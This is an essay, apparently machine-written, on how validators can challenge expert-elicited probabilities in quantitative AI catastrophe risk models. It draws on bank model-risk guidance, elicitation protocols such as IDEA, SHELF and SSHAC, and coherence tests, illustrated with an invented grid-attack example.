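# Challenging expert-elicited probabilities in quantitative AI catastrophe risk models

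## Why outcomes cannot check these probabilities

A quantitative risk model splits a harm into steps, gives each step a number, and computes from those numbers how likely and how large the harm is. Engineers began building such models for nuclear plants and aircraft in the mid-twentieth century, and researchers have recently started building them for catastrophes that AI systems might cause or make easier, such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons, or people losing control of an AI system. Many of the numbers in the AI models are elicited probabilities, which modellers obtained by asking people for their judgment rather than by counting events. The catastrophes have not happened, so nobody can check the judgments against a record of outcomes. Anyone deciding whether such a model is fit for use therefore needs other grounds for the decision.

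### A model with three factors

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) computes risk as the product of three terms: how often a harmful sequence of events starts, the probability that it then runs to its end, and the size of the harm if it does.

In an invented example, groups use an AI system to help them attack electricity grids. They make four serious attempts a year, each attempt has a 1 in 400 chance of blacking out a whole region, and each such blackout costs $50 billion. The model then gives 4 × 1/400 = 0.01 successful attacks a year, or about a 1% chance of a success in any one year. The expected loss is 0.01 × $50 billion, or $500 million a year. Each input is a parameter of the model.

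Suppose a second expert puts the chance of success at 1 in 4,000 and nothing else changes. The annual probability drops to 0.1% and the expected loss to $50 million. A regulator with a limit of $100 million a year would stop the system based on the first expert's answer but allow it based on the second's.

Real models are more detailed than this. Murray and colleagues split the frequency into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes in a year, and they give every tactic in the attack its own chance of success. They first estimate a baseline, which is the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI, and then the uplift, which is the increase in the risk, or in one of its parameters, caused by access to an AI system. If the groups in the example would have a 1 in 1,000 chance without AI, the uplift on that parameter is the rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 400. They also ask each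 expert for a most likely value and an interval around it, and run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges and collects the results into a distribution. A companion paper applies the method to cyberattacks.

Modellers ask experts for probabilities because the evidence they would prefer is unavailable. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, write that modellers would rather have a test of each step under conditions close to real use, or a history of incidents. They find that the history is missing and the realistic tests are intractable. Data are often lacking even for the baseline.

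*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), which grew out of a workshop of 22 experts, covers the alternatives in more detail. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, are useful for telling whether a capability exists, but much less useful for telling how likely anyone is to use it, or with what result. Incident records suffer from selective reporting, and the usual databases of software vulnerabilities typically leave out whether AI played a part. Modellers therefore use expert judgment to get from what they can measure to what the model needs. Jackson and colleagues describe this as partly compensating for shortcomings in how evaluators design their tests, and add that experts also struggle without any data to start from.

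### The validator's job

Banks have dealt with a milder form of this problem for years. They rely on models of loan defaults and trading losses, and US supervisors want a validator, a person or team independent of the builders, to look for faults in each model and judge whether the model is fit for its use.

The current US description of the job is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually cited as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It replaced SR 11-7, issued in April 2011.

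Both letters emphasise "effective challenge", which the 2026 wording defines as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate the risk in a model and bring about appropriate changes to it. The challengers must have the expertise to do this, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get a change made. Standing is the easiest requirement to neglect. By this definition, even a fine critique is not effective challenge if nobody has to act on it. The older wording, preserved in the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), lists incentives, competence and influence. It describes a pattern of actual cases in which validation led somebody to change a model or its use as a practical sign of influence.

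Participants in the AI workshop reached similar views about independence. They thought an organisation that sells services to a model's developers should not later audit the same model. Some wanted AI companies to supply the baseline risk models and outsiders to validate, dispute or extend them with their own information.

The 2026 letter divides validation into three parts:

- Conceptual soundness. The validator examines the design of the model, including its assumptions, its choice of data and the qualitative judgments in it.
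- Outcomes analysis. The validator compares the model's outputs with what then happened.
- Ongoing monitoring. The validator, or somebody else, keeps checking whether the model still performs as the world around it changes.

Where a model's design relies substantially on expert judgment, the regulators write, "quantitative outcomes analysis helps to evaluate the quality of that judgment." This is sensible for a bank. If a model of defaults uses loan officers' opinions, a few years of defaults will show whether those opinions were accurate. A validator of an AI catastrophe model cannot follow the same advice, because nobody can compare the model's probabilities with outcomes.

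The bank guidance applies to AI catastrophe models only by loose analogy. SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards even for banks, and the regulators expect it to matter mostly to those with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI (systems that produce text or other content, and systems that act on their own) as too new and fast-changing. That footnote concerns AI models that banks use, whereas a catastrophe model is a calculation about AI. But it would bear directly on a calculation that took some of its estimates from a language model, as Murray and colleagues have tried doing. The definition of "model" has also narrowed. In 2011 the Federal Reserve expressly included methods whose inputs are "partially or wholly qualitative or based on expert judgment". The 2026 definition lacks that clause and excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, which fairly describes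 the grid example above. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (November 2026), a framework for bank examiners, does cover generative and agentic AI, but again as tools for tasks such as lending and payments. None of these documents gives anyone authority over a model of AI catastrophe, but a validator can still borrow the division of labour and the list of tests.

### What ten quiet years would prove

The two experts' estimates for grid attacks imply annual risks of 1% and 0.1%. Perhaps one could check them simply by waiting ten years and comparing them with what happened.

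If the annual risk is 1%, the chance of ten years without a successful attack is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904. If it is 0.1%, the chance is 0.999¹⁰, or 0.990. A decade without a successful attack is therefore by far the most likely outcome under either expert's estimate. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly that outcome favors the lower estimate. It is the outcome's probability under the lower estimate divided by its probability under the higher one, which is 0.990/0.904, or about 1.1. Someone who began the decade thinking the two experts equally likely to be right would end it giving the more optimistic one a 52% chance of being right.

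Reaching a likelihood ratio of 10, which is respectable evidence but hardly proof, would take about 254 years. Banks can test some of their forecasts much faster because they get many more trials. The FDIC's example of testing against outcomes is value-at-risk, a forecast of the trading loss that a bank will exceed on only a small share of days. A bank gets around 250 trials a year, so one year without an excess loss distinguishes a 1% share from a 0.1% share about as well as 250 years without a grid attack would distinguish the same two annual probabilities.

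Years without a catastrophe are strong evidence against high probability estimates, as the table shows for a risk that stays the same from year to year.

| Annual risk | Chance of ten quiet years | Quiet years until that chance would be below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.028 | 9 |
| 10% | 0.349 | 29 |
| 1% | 0.904 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.990 | 2,995 |

A decade without a catastrophe would be evidence against an expert's estimate of 30%. Murray and colleagues make the same point about biological weapons, where the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. But the disputes that matter for policy are often about probabilities well below any bound that a decade or two can set.

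The table also makes the method look more informative than it is, because it assumes a constant risk. Jackson and colleagues list sudden shifts in risk, as AI systems improve, among the features that distinguish AI from older safety problems. Ten years without an incident under one generation of systems would therefore be little evidence about the next. The baseline also becomes harder to observe. Once attackers routinely use AI, there will be few new records of attacks made without it, and so little historical data for estimating uplift.

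A catastrophe would be far more informative than its absence, because at least one successful attack within the decade is nearly ten times as probable at 1% a year as at 0.1%. But it would test only the product of the first two parameters, the number of attempts a year and the probability that each succeeds. Four attempts a year at 1 in 400 and forty at 1 in 4,000 both give 0.01 successful attacks a year, and nobody could tell from a blackout which pair was right. The evidence would also come too late, because the model was meant to help people prevent the blackout.

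Jackson and colleagues put this at the centre of their account of validation. A model of flood losses can be checked against flood records, they note, but the catastrophes in AI risk models have not occurred, and the near misses that might stand in for them are poorly documented. Cybersecurity is among the best-documented of these fields, and even there the damage figures differ so much between sources that testing a model on past years is hard. They conclude that nobody can show a risk model to be valid without ever comparing it with outcomes, and that the outcomes are exactly what the model exists to avoid. The workshop did not resolve this. What it left open is which standards of validation are both achievable and good enough to justify using a model, given that the aim is to help people decide reasonably under uncertainty and not to predict the future perfectly. (Some critics go further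 and hold that numbers of this kind should not inform policy at all.)

### What a validator can still test

The 2011 bank guidance is more useful here than the letter that replaced it, because it covers cases where outcomes are missing. Under the FDIC's version, banks should compare long-range forecasts with outcomes in the long run and evaluate the models over shorter periods in the meantime, including with "early warning" measures that start soon after a model goes into use. Where data are too thin for that, banks should pay more attention to the model's limitations and inform senior management of them. The guidance also calls for people to make judgmental assessments systematically, support them well and document them, none of which requires outcomes.

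Some parts of a catastrophe model can be checked against outcomes, even though the probability of the catastrophe itself can't. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking single parameters against uplift studies, experiments that measure how much better novices do at a task with an AI system's help. In the grid example, such a study might test whether novices can complete one stage of an attack, but it couldn't test how many groups will try or how the grid's operators would respond. Predictions about common harms can also be checked. Murray and colleagues observe that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage from cybercrime and the yearly totals barely change, that is reason enough for a review.

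For the rest, a validator can put five things to the test, and the first expert's 1 in 400 will do to illustrate them.

Validators review the elicitation process first because they can check whether a record of it exists. They ask who chose the expert and from what pool, how the question was worded, whether "success" meant a regional blackout or any loss of power, and whether the expert answered before or after hearing the others' views. Two validators who disagree completely about the danger of grid attacks can still agree that a question was ambiguous.

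A validator can also check whether an expert's answers are consistent with each other. Suppose the same expert who gave the attack a 1 in 400 chance of success is asked separately about its first stage, and gives attackers a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past it. Both estimates can't be right, because an attack that has to pass through that stage can't succeed more often than attackers get past it. The validator can find this error without learning anything about grids, though it remains unclear which of the two numbers to change.

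A validator can also test the experts on other questions. Nobody can score the 1 in 400 estimate, but the same expert can give probabilities for questions whose answers the validator already knows or will know within months. If events the expert considers 90% likely happen only 60% of the time, that is a reason to doubt the expert's other figures. The reason is stronger when the test questions closely resemble the ones in the model.

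The method of combining expert opinions is a choice, and it can change the result a good deal. The ordinary average of two experts' estimates, 1 in 400 and 1 in 4,000, is about 1 in 730. Their geometric mean, which averages them on a logarithmic scale, is about 1 in 1,260. With four attempts a year and $50 billion at stake, the expected annual loss is $275 million using the first and $158 million using the second.

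The last thing to check is how much each input influences the output. Jackson and colleagues reason that if the result hardly moves when a parameter varies widely, errors in that parameter matter less. They add that a model can pass such tests and still misrepresent the real risk. The grid model multiplies its parameters together, so doubling any one of them doubles the result, and the most important difference between them is how uncertain each one is. If estimates of the damage run from $40 billion to $60 billion while estimates of the chance of success differ by a factor of ten, the validator would do better to focus on the chance of success.

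## Auditing how the judgments were collected

The validator's first job is to review how the modellers obtained figures such as the 1 in 400 for grid attacks. Validators usually compare the modellers' method with an elicitation protocol, a fixed procedure for choosing experts, questioning them, letting them discuss and recording their answers.

### Four ways to run a panel

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed Delphi, the oldest protocol still in wide use, in the 1950s. An organiser sends every expert the same questionnaire, collects the answers, and returns an anonymous summary, often with the reasons people gave. The experts then revise their answers, and the cycle repeats until the answers settle or the planned rounds run out. Anonymity lets a junior analyst contradict a famous professor without repercussions. The review *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation*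 (2015) counts this reduced social pressure as a major strength compared with other group methods. The summary still creates some pressure to conform, because an expert who learns that everyone else said 1 in 1,000 may move towards that figure just to avoid being the odd one out.

Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe a modified Delphi method that Murray and colleagues adopted for their AI risk models. IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert looks into the questions and gives a private answer. A facilitator then shows the group all the answers under code names and leads a discussion. Each expert gives a second private answer, and an analyst combines these second answers mathematically. The experts don't have to agree. The discussion is meant to show whether they read the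 questions the same way and to bring out evidence that some of them lacked.

In the guide's example, six experts estimated the average density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. Five gave 0.50 or less, but the sixth gave an estimate so high that the group's mean was 10.16. After discussion, three experts changed their answers and the mean fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. An analyst could have got a similar result by deleting the outlier, but Hemming and colleagues advise against that unless the answer is plainly impossible. For a question about AI, there is no true figure to check the estimates against afterwards, and the outlier may be the only expert who understood the problem.

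In IDEA's four-step question, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the two bounds. The bounds come first so that experts consider how they might be wrong before committing to a best guess. For the probability of a single event, the protocol drops the last step because people struggle to say how confident they are in their own degree of belief.

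The four-step version suits the grid model's success rate if the question is phrased as a frequency: of 4,000 serious attempts, how many would black out a region? Suppose an expert gives a lower bound of 2, an upper bound of 30 and a best guess of 10, and is 60% sure the interval contains the true value. Experts choose different confidence levels, so the analyst stretches every interval to a common level, say 90%, to compare them. Here that means multiplying the distance from the best guess to each bound by 90/60, or 1.5. The upper bound becomes 10 + 20 × 1.5 = 40. The lower bound becomes 10 − 8 × 1.5 = −2, which is impossible, so the analyst sets it to zero. Stretching on a logarithmic scale would have given roughly 0.9 to 52. Hemming and colleagues use the straight-line version because it is simple and the stretched intervals are mainly for comparison within the group. They tell experts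 to correct any interval that misrepresents their views. A validator should find out whether any expert did so, and which set of bounds went into the model.

The term "best guess" can cause a similar problem. IDEA doesn't define it as a mean, a median or a mode, whereas Murray and colleagues treat the central estimate as a mode, the single most likely value. The difference matters when the distribution is lopsided. For example, if a lognormal distribution, which is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, has a 90% interval from a tenth of the median to ten times the median, its median is about 7 times its mode and its mean is about 19 times its mode. So if an expert gives the median, the value as likely to be too high as too low, treating it as the mode changes their answer.

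The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, ends in a group judgment instead of an average. The experts read a common dossier of evidence, practise on a training question and write down private judgments. A facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers, displays the curves and opens a discussion. The group then agrees on the single distribution that a rational impartial observer would hold after hearing the whole discussion. An expert who estimates 1 in 400 and another who estimates 1 in 4,000 can both accept that such an observer would take each view seriously, without either changing their own. This protects against a mechanical average that none of the experts would defend. It also gives the facilitator and the most persuasive experts a lot of influence, so the validator needs to see the private curves as well as the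 final one.

The most elaborate of these procedures comes from earthquake engineering. In the 1980s, two large studies used expert assessments to estimate seismic hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States, and their results differed significantly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and two other sponsors responded by forming the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which gave the method its name. NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) sets out four levels of study, with the largest increase in time and cost between levels 2 and 3.

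In a level 3 SSHAC study, a team gathers the existing data and models, hears advocates of rival models argue at a workshop, and then builds its own model. That model should represent the best estimate, the shape of the uncertainty around it, and the outer limits of what is technically defensible. Team members have to assess rival models impartially, including any they built themselves. They may not give a token weight to a view they find indefensible just to look inclusive. According to the NRC, ordinary elicitation assumes that experts can already answer the questions, whereas a SSHAC team is supposed to learn during the project. The SSHAC approach seems to fit AI catastrophe better, since an expert on power grids may never have watched an AI system attempt an intrusion.

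The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove that a team has captured the range of defensible views, and that the study would be unnecessary if such a test existed. Assurance has to come from how faithfully the team followed the procedure and from an independent panel's endorsement. Validators of an AI risk model are in much the same position, but they lack anything comparable to seismologists' long record of smaller earthquakes.

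### Watching the panel or reading the file afterwards

The NRC calls its reviewers a participatory peer review panel because they follow the study from beginning to end. They review the project plan and the choice of team members, attend every workshop, and send written comments after each one. At least one reviewer sits in on every formal working meeting. They can propose experts whom the team has overlooked, and at the third workshop they question the team directly about its preliminary model. To complete the review, they must write a closure letter after the final report, saying whether the project met the requirements for its level and whether the team adequately defended and documented its technical assessments.

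The panel judges only the reasons the team gives for its choices, not whether its members would have chosen the same weights. Members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their employers, and must not be drawn into the modelling.

A reviewer who joins early can get an ambiguous question rewritten before anyone answers it. If the reviewer finds the problem a year later, the only options are to report it or to ask for the exercise to be run again with experts who remember their earlier answers. An observer also hears things that rarely reach the minutes, such as a senior figure shutting down an argument with a joke.

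A reviewer who has sat through every meeting and seen the team adopt several of their suggestions has a small stake in the result. The NRC's rules reduce this problem but don't remove it. A reviewer who comes in afterwards has no such stake but depends entirely on the paperwork, which is often poor. Hemming and colleagues, drawing on earlier reviews, report that few elicitations in conservation science give enough detail for anyone to evaluate or repeat them.

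A model that a regulator means to rely on should probably have both an observer who can hold back a bad question and a separate reviewer who sees only the file. If the budget allows only one early intervention, showing the validator the draft questions and the proposed list of experts would catch a good share of the errors that nobody can fix later.

### Who was asked, and who said no

A validator who reviews the elicitation afterwards can check the records in the order in which errors would have entered, starting with the invitations. The validator needs to know who declined, who never replied and who dropped out, as well as who took part.

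Suppose the organisers of the grid study invite 100 specialists, 30 of whom are seriously worried about AI. If 60% of the worried specialists and 20% of the others accept, the panel has 18 worried members and 14 others. Worried specialists are then 56% of the panel but 30% of the field, even though no one has behaved improperly. The bias could equally run the other way, for instance if the most worried people work at AI companies that forbid them to take part.

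Real surveys are vulnerable to this. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, had a response rate of about 17% in 2022. That year the Forecasting Research Institute also ran a tournament on threats to humanity, later analysed in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). It compared specialists with superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The institute advertised widely, partly through blogs and Twitter, and picked 80 specialists from hundreds of applicants. About 42% of them had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI catastrophe is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the specialists then dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. The specialists' median therefore can't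 be taken as the opinion of their professions, though none of this shows that they were wrong.

The next check is whether the panel's expertise covers both AI and the system under attack. "How much would this AI system help an attacker get past the first stage?" requires knowledge of AI systems and of grids, and Murray and colleagues cite the lack of people with such combined expertise as one reason for experimenting with language models as estimators. When nobody has both, the organisers can put the two kinds of specialist in one group and rely on discussion, or divide the question so that each answers the part they know. The file should show who was competent to estimate each parameter. If only two people on a panel of fifteen know how grid operators restore power, the estimate for that step rests on those two, even if the report presents it as the judgment of all fifteen.

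Job titles don't help much in identifying people who will give good judgments, and Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that age, publications and peer recommendations are very poor guides. The best guide they know of is past performance on closely related questions, which Cooke's method uses systematically by scoring experts on questions with known answers. They recommend admitting anyone who can understand the question, vigorously pursuing diversity, and aiming for 10 to 20 people, since groups gain little accuracy beyond about 6 to 12.

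Conflicts of interest need recording too. The NRC doesn't automatically disqualify people who have them, but it wants them documented and prefers that no single organisation dominate a team. In an AI study, the obvious conflict is an employee estimating the danger of their employer's product, but a researcher whose grants depend on the danger being large also has one. If the file lists each expert's affiliation next to their estimate, a validator can quickly check whether the AI company's staff gave systematically lower figures than everyone else.

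### What the experts had already seen

Anchoring means starting from a given number and adjusting too little. Hemming and colleagues warn that experts anchor on figures in background material even when the figures are irrelevant, so they hold the material back until everyone has answered once. The organisers of the existential-risk tournament instead supplied earlier expert estimates, where these existed, before participants first answered. There is a case for this, since ignorance also causes error, but it means the first answers were not independent of the literature.

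Questions about uplift can anchor experts on the success rate without AI. If the briefing pack puts that rate at 1 in 1,000 and asks what it would be with AI, an expert who would otherwise have said 1 in 50 may adjust only to 1 in 400. The remedy is to ask for the expert's own baseline before revealing the modellers' figure. If that baseline is 1 in 200, an answer of 1 in 400 with AI makes sense only if the expert thinks AI hinders attackers. Otherwise, the validator has good reason to suspect that the pack influenced the answer.

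Experts can also anchor on the model's results. The NRC worries about reactor projects whose sponsor has already chosen a plant design certified for a certain level of shaking, because experts might adjust their estimates to keep the hazard below that level. It recommends presenting early results only as ratios to a reference case, so that the team can see which issues matter without seeing how high the hazard is. It also discourages teams from writing up preliminary models in detail, since people who have spent weeks on a document are reluctant to abandon it. In the grid example, the regulator's limit is $100 million a year. Experts who see a running total of $110 million while they answer can tell that a slightly lower estimate could bring the total under the limit.

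The NRC also says the most effective way to counter such biases is to make experts aware of them, though it acknowledges that its account of the psychology is simplified. Hiding the total from experts is safer, because it works even on those who think they are immune.

### How much wording can move an answer

Validators sometimes treat question wording as a matter of tidiness. The evidence suggests that it can matter more than the choice of experts.

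In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and randomly assigned them different versions of some questions. It asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could take over every occupation on the same terms. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates ought to be close. The pooled forecasts put a 50% chance on the first milestone by 2047 and on the second by 2116. These forecasts are dated because AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, but the 69-year gap still suggests that the wording of the question strongly affected the answers.

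In the same survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Among researchers given a narrower version, in which the cause had to be a human inability to control AI systems, the median was 10%. Every case that fits the narrower description also fits the broader one, so the narrower outcome can't be more probable. Different people answered each version, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but they were assigned at random, so a real difference of opinion between the groups is an unlikely explanation. Naming a specific mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

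A far larger effect appeared when the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely humanity was to die out by 2100. The median answer was 5% when respondents gave percentages. It fell by about six orders of magnitude, to below 1 in 10 million, when they gave "1 in X" odds and saw examples of very unlikely events. Because the format and the examples changed together, the comparison can't show which caused the drop. A percentage scale may lead people to choose whole numbers between 1 and 99, and the examples may lead them to give very small odds. Neither figure clearly reflects what respondents believed, and many may have had no opinion definite enough to put a number on.

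A change of format would probably move experts with settled views, and superforecasters who use probabilities daily, much less. But even a sixth of the movement on a logarithmic scale would shift experts' answers by a factor of ten, which is the whole gap between the two experts on grid attacks. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

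Hemming and colleagues recommend frequency formats because they are less ambiguous, and "of 4,000 serious attempts, how many would succeed?" is certainly clearer than "how likely is success?" But whoever writes the question must choose the number of attempts, and that choice may affect the answer. With 100 attempts, an expert who thinks success is rare has few options besides 0 or 1. The same expert might give a very low estimate if the question specified a million.

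The validator can ask for a trial in which half the panel gets one version and half the other, though panels are so small that the trial will be crude. If experts' estimates typically vary by a factor of ten either way (a standard deviation of one order of magnitude) and eight people answer each version, the standard error of the difference between the group averages is half an order of magnitude. An effect smaller than about tenfold would then be hard to distinguish from chance. The trial would detect a distortion as large as the one in the public survey but miss a threefold one, which could still change the expected loss from grid attacks from $500 million to about $170 million.

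A validator can check much of the wording without an experiment. Hemming and colleagues recommend that every question specify the time, place and units, and that at least two outside specialists read the drafts. The validator can also ask three grid engineers to say in their own words what "a successful attack" means. If only one of them counts a twenty-minute outage in a single city, the panel's disagreement about probability may have come partly from different readings of the term.

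### Before and after discussion

The first-round answers are valuable only if participants gave them separately. The IDEA protocol forbids participants to talk to one another about the questions before the discussion, though they may consult anyone else. A validator can check the dates on the first-round forms against the date of the meeting, and should ask for the original forms, because a summary table made later can't show whether an answer changed. Separate answers may still share a source, and five experts who all relied on the same threat report provide fewer than five independent opinions.

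The validator next compares the experts' answers between rounds. Five experts on the grid question might first answer 1 in 4,000, 1 in 2,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 400 and 1 in 50, then, after an afternoon's discussion, 1 in 500, 1 in 400, 1 in 400, 1 in 400 and 1 in 300. The highest estimate falls from 80 times the lowest to less than twice it. The estimates may have converged because someone produced persuasive evidence, because the expert at 1 in 50 had misread the question, or because the expert at 1 in 400 runs the laboratory where two of the others hope to work. The numbers would be the same in each case, so the validator needs the reasons the experts wrote down when they changed their estimates. If they wrote none, the first-round spread is the better measure of uncertainty, and the model should be run on it as well.

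There is good evidence that structured discussion improves judgments on questions with checkable answers. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) applied the method to a natural resource management problem. They found that pooled judgments almost always outperformed individual ones, and that the modified Delphi process removed ambiguities and further improved the estimates. It is uncertain whether this carries over to AI catastrophe. Karger and colleagues report that four months of discussion in the existential-risk tournament, with incentives to persuade, left both sides' views roughly unchanged. A later project brought together 22 people from opposite extremes, with one camp putting the risk from AI at 25% and the other at 0.1%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each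 and came to understand one another's arguments, but their views converged very little.

Given that history, a panel's failure to converge doesn't necessarily mean it was badly run. A validator should be more curious about rapid agreement on a contested AI parameter.

### Three false numbers

These checks all examine how the judgments were collected. A validator can also test the resulting probabilities by planting errors among them. For example, the validator might falsify three of the panel's probabilities, mix them with nine genuine ones, and send all twelve to a reviewer, who then objects to the three false ones.

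Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the panel's estimates can't be checked against them. But a validator who plants errors among the estimates knows which numbers the panel did not produce, and can check whether a reviewer finds them. If the reviewer could not tell the panel's estimates from invented ones, it would be hard to argue that the estimates reflected much knowledge.

Catching all three fakes would be more impressive if the reviewer objected to few of the nine genuine figures. A reviewer who picked three of the 12 figures at random would catch all three fakes once in 220 tries on average. One who objected to nine at random would catch them all 38% of the time, and one who objected to everything would always catch them. The size of the changes also matters, since changing 40% to 4% should be much easier to spot than changing it to 25%.

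Even on the most favourable reading, three catches are a small sample. A reviewer who detects only 37% of such falsifications would still catch all three about one time in twenty, so the result doesn't rule out a fairly mediocre detection rate. With only one reviewer, we also can't separate the quality of the estimates from the reviewer's skill.

The deeper limit is that the reviewer compares the numbers with the field's beliefs. This can expose a typing error, a misplaced decimal point or an invented figure, but not a mistake that the panel and the reviewer share, because it looks plausible to both. If the whole profession had underestimated how quickly AI systems would learn to move through a utility's network, a reviewer from that profession might well have objected to the correct number.

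A larger version of the exercise would still take little effort, and the validator would learn more from it. Five reviewers could each receive 12 estimates, with a different three altered for each reviewer. Some estimates would be changed by a factor of two and others by a factor of ten, some up and some down, and the reviewers would not be told how many had been altered. If they worked separately and caught all 15 changes, the detection rate would likely be above 80%. Misses would be just as useful, because they would show how large an error can be before an expert notices it. If reviewers reliably catch tenfold changes but miss twofold ones, the model's users will know roughly how finely the field can distinguish probabilities, and will have no reason to debate an estimate's second digit.

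## Checking the judgments for contradictions

An expert's probabilities are coherent if, taken together, they obey the rules of probability. A reviewer can check this using only the expert's answers and some arithmetic, without the knowledge of the field needed to catch a planted error.

### Five rules that need no outcomes

In the table, P(A) is the probability of A, and "given B" means assuming B is true. The examples use the grid model, in which the first expert said 1 in 400 serious attempts would black out a region.

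| Test | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 1 in 400 attempts succeed; 98% fail |
| Subsets | P(A) ≤ P(B) if every case of A is a case of B | 1 in 300 cause a blackout longer than a day; 1 in 400 cause a blackout of any length |
| Periods | P(A within 5 years) ≤ P(A within 10 years) | 4% within five years; 3% within ten |
| Conditions | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 1 in 400 overall; 1 in 100 if the attackers use AI; 50% chance that they do |
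| Monotonicity | P(A given stronger AI) ≥ P(A given weaker AI) | 1 in 400 with the weaker system; 1 in 600 with the stronger |

In the first violation, the expert's probabilities of success and failure, 0.25% and 98%, add up to 98.25% instead of 100%. If 98% of attempts fail, then 2% succeed, which raises the expected loss from $500 million a year to $4 billion. The mismatch looks like rounding. People round freely near 100%, where rounding distorts a catastrophe model most. The validator can restate the two answers as 10 and 80 successes out of 4,000 attempts and ask the expert which is closer.

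When an expert rates a subset as more likely than the set that contains it, it helps to ask what they had in mind for each question. They may have thought of sabotaged transformers, which take months to replace, only when asked about day-long blackouts. In that case, they should raise the general estimate.

Some answers about different time periods are suspicious without being contradictory. Suppose an expert gives a probability of 1% for next year and 30% for the next decade. A constant 1% a year would give only 9.6% over the decade, so the expert's answers imply an average of about 3.8% a year over the other nine years. The validator should ask whether the expert expects the annual risk to nearly quadruple, and why.

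The conditional test is probably the most useful for AI, because so many estimates begin with "if AI systems can do X". *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* contains a real pair of numbers. Its median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several specified capabilities. If 0.3% is the overall estimate, the capabilities can't be more than 20% likely, because 1.5% × 20% already uses up the whole 0.3%. That was coherent for people who thought the capabilities were years away, and according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a summary of the study, they expected to wait until at least 2030. The summary adds that AI systems had already reached some of them. Once all of them have arrived, an expert must either raise the overall estimate to 1.5% or explain why the conditional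 one was too high. (These are medians, so the validator would have to check each expert's own pair.)

Monotonicity is an assumption about the world, not a law of probability. It can fail if a stronger AI system helps defenders more than attackers, or refuses more requests. The assumption holds only if the question fixes the defences and specifies that attackers have full use of the system, so a violation may mean that the question left out one of these conditions.

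For every rule, the validator should ask the related questions some distance apart, because asking them side by side mostly tests the expert's arithmetic. If the answers conflict, the validator should show the expert both, without hinting at which one to change, and ask for a revision or a reason why both can stand. The validator should keep a record of the original answers, any new ones and the explanation. Software can adjust a set of probabilities to the nearest coherent set, but it will compromise between two answers even when one is a considered judgment and the other comes from misreading the question.

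### Eighteen risks at 10%

A validator can run the same tests on published results. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk in three Delphi rounds in late 2025. By the experts' average estimate, 18 of the 24 had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody added new safeguards.

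Suppose each of the 18 categories had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophes were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.9¹⁸, or 15%, so the chance of at least one would be 85%. If they all happened together or not at all, it would be 10%. The study's averages imply a minimum of 21.5%, because the experts gave that probability to one category, dangerous capabilities, alone.

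An 85% chance of catastrophe by September 2030 sounds absurd to many people, but that alone doesn't show that the experts were careless. Saeri and colleagues anticipate this objection in a footnote, saying that they did not assess the joint probability and that the outcomes are likely correlated. A validator needs to know what counted as a catastrophe and whose answers went into each average before accusing anyone of a contradiction.

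The definition of catastrophe is broader than the word suggests. Experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. The top level covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harms such as a total surveillance state. One expert who rated discrimination by AI systems thought that moderate safeguards would struggle to keep losses below $20 billion a year. Over five years, that adds up to $100 billion, even if no single event would ordinarily be called a catastrophe. Another expert asked whether the scale meant absolute harm or the difference from a world without AI. Experts who resolved these points differently were estimating different quantities.

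Breadth of definition also explains an apparent conflict with forecasting tournaments, which, as Saeri and colleagues note, gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Those tournaments used far stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths. Every such event would also pass the million-death mark, so under the subset rule the tournament figures must be lower, though the rule doesn't determine by how much.

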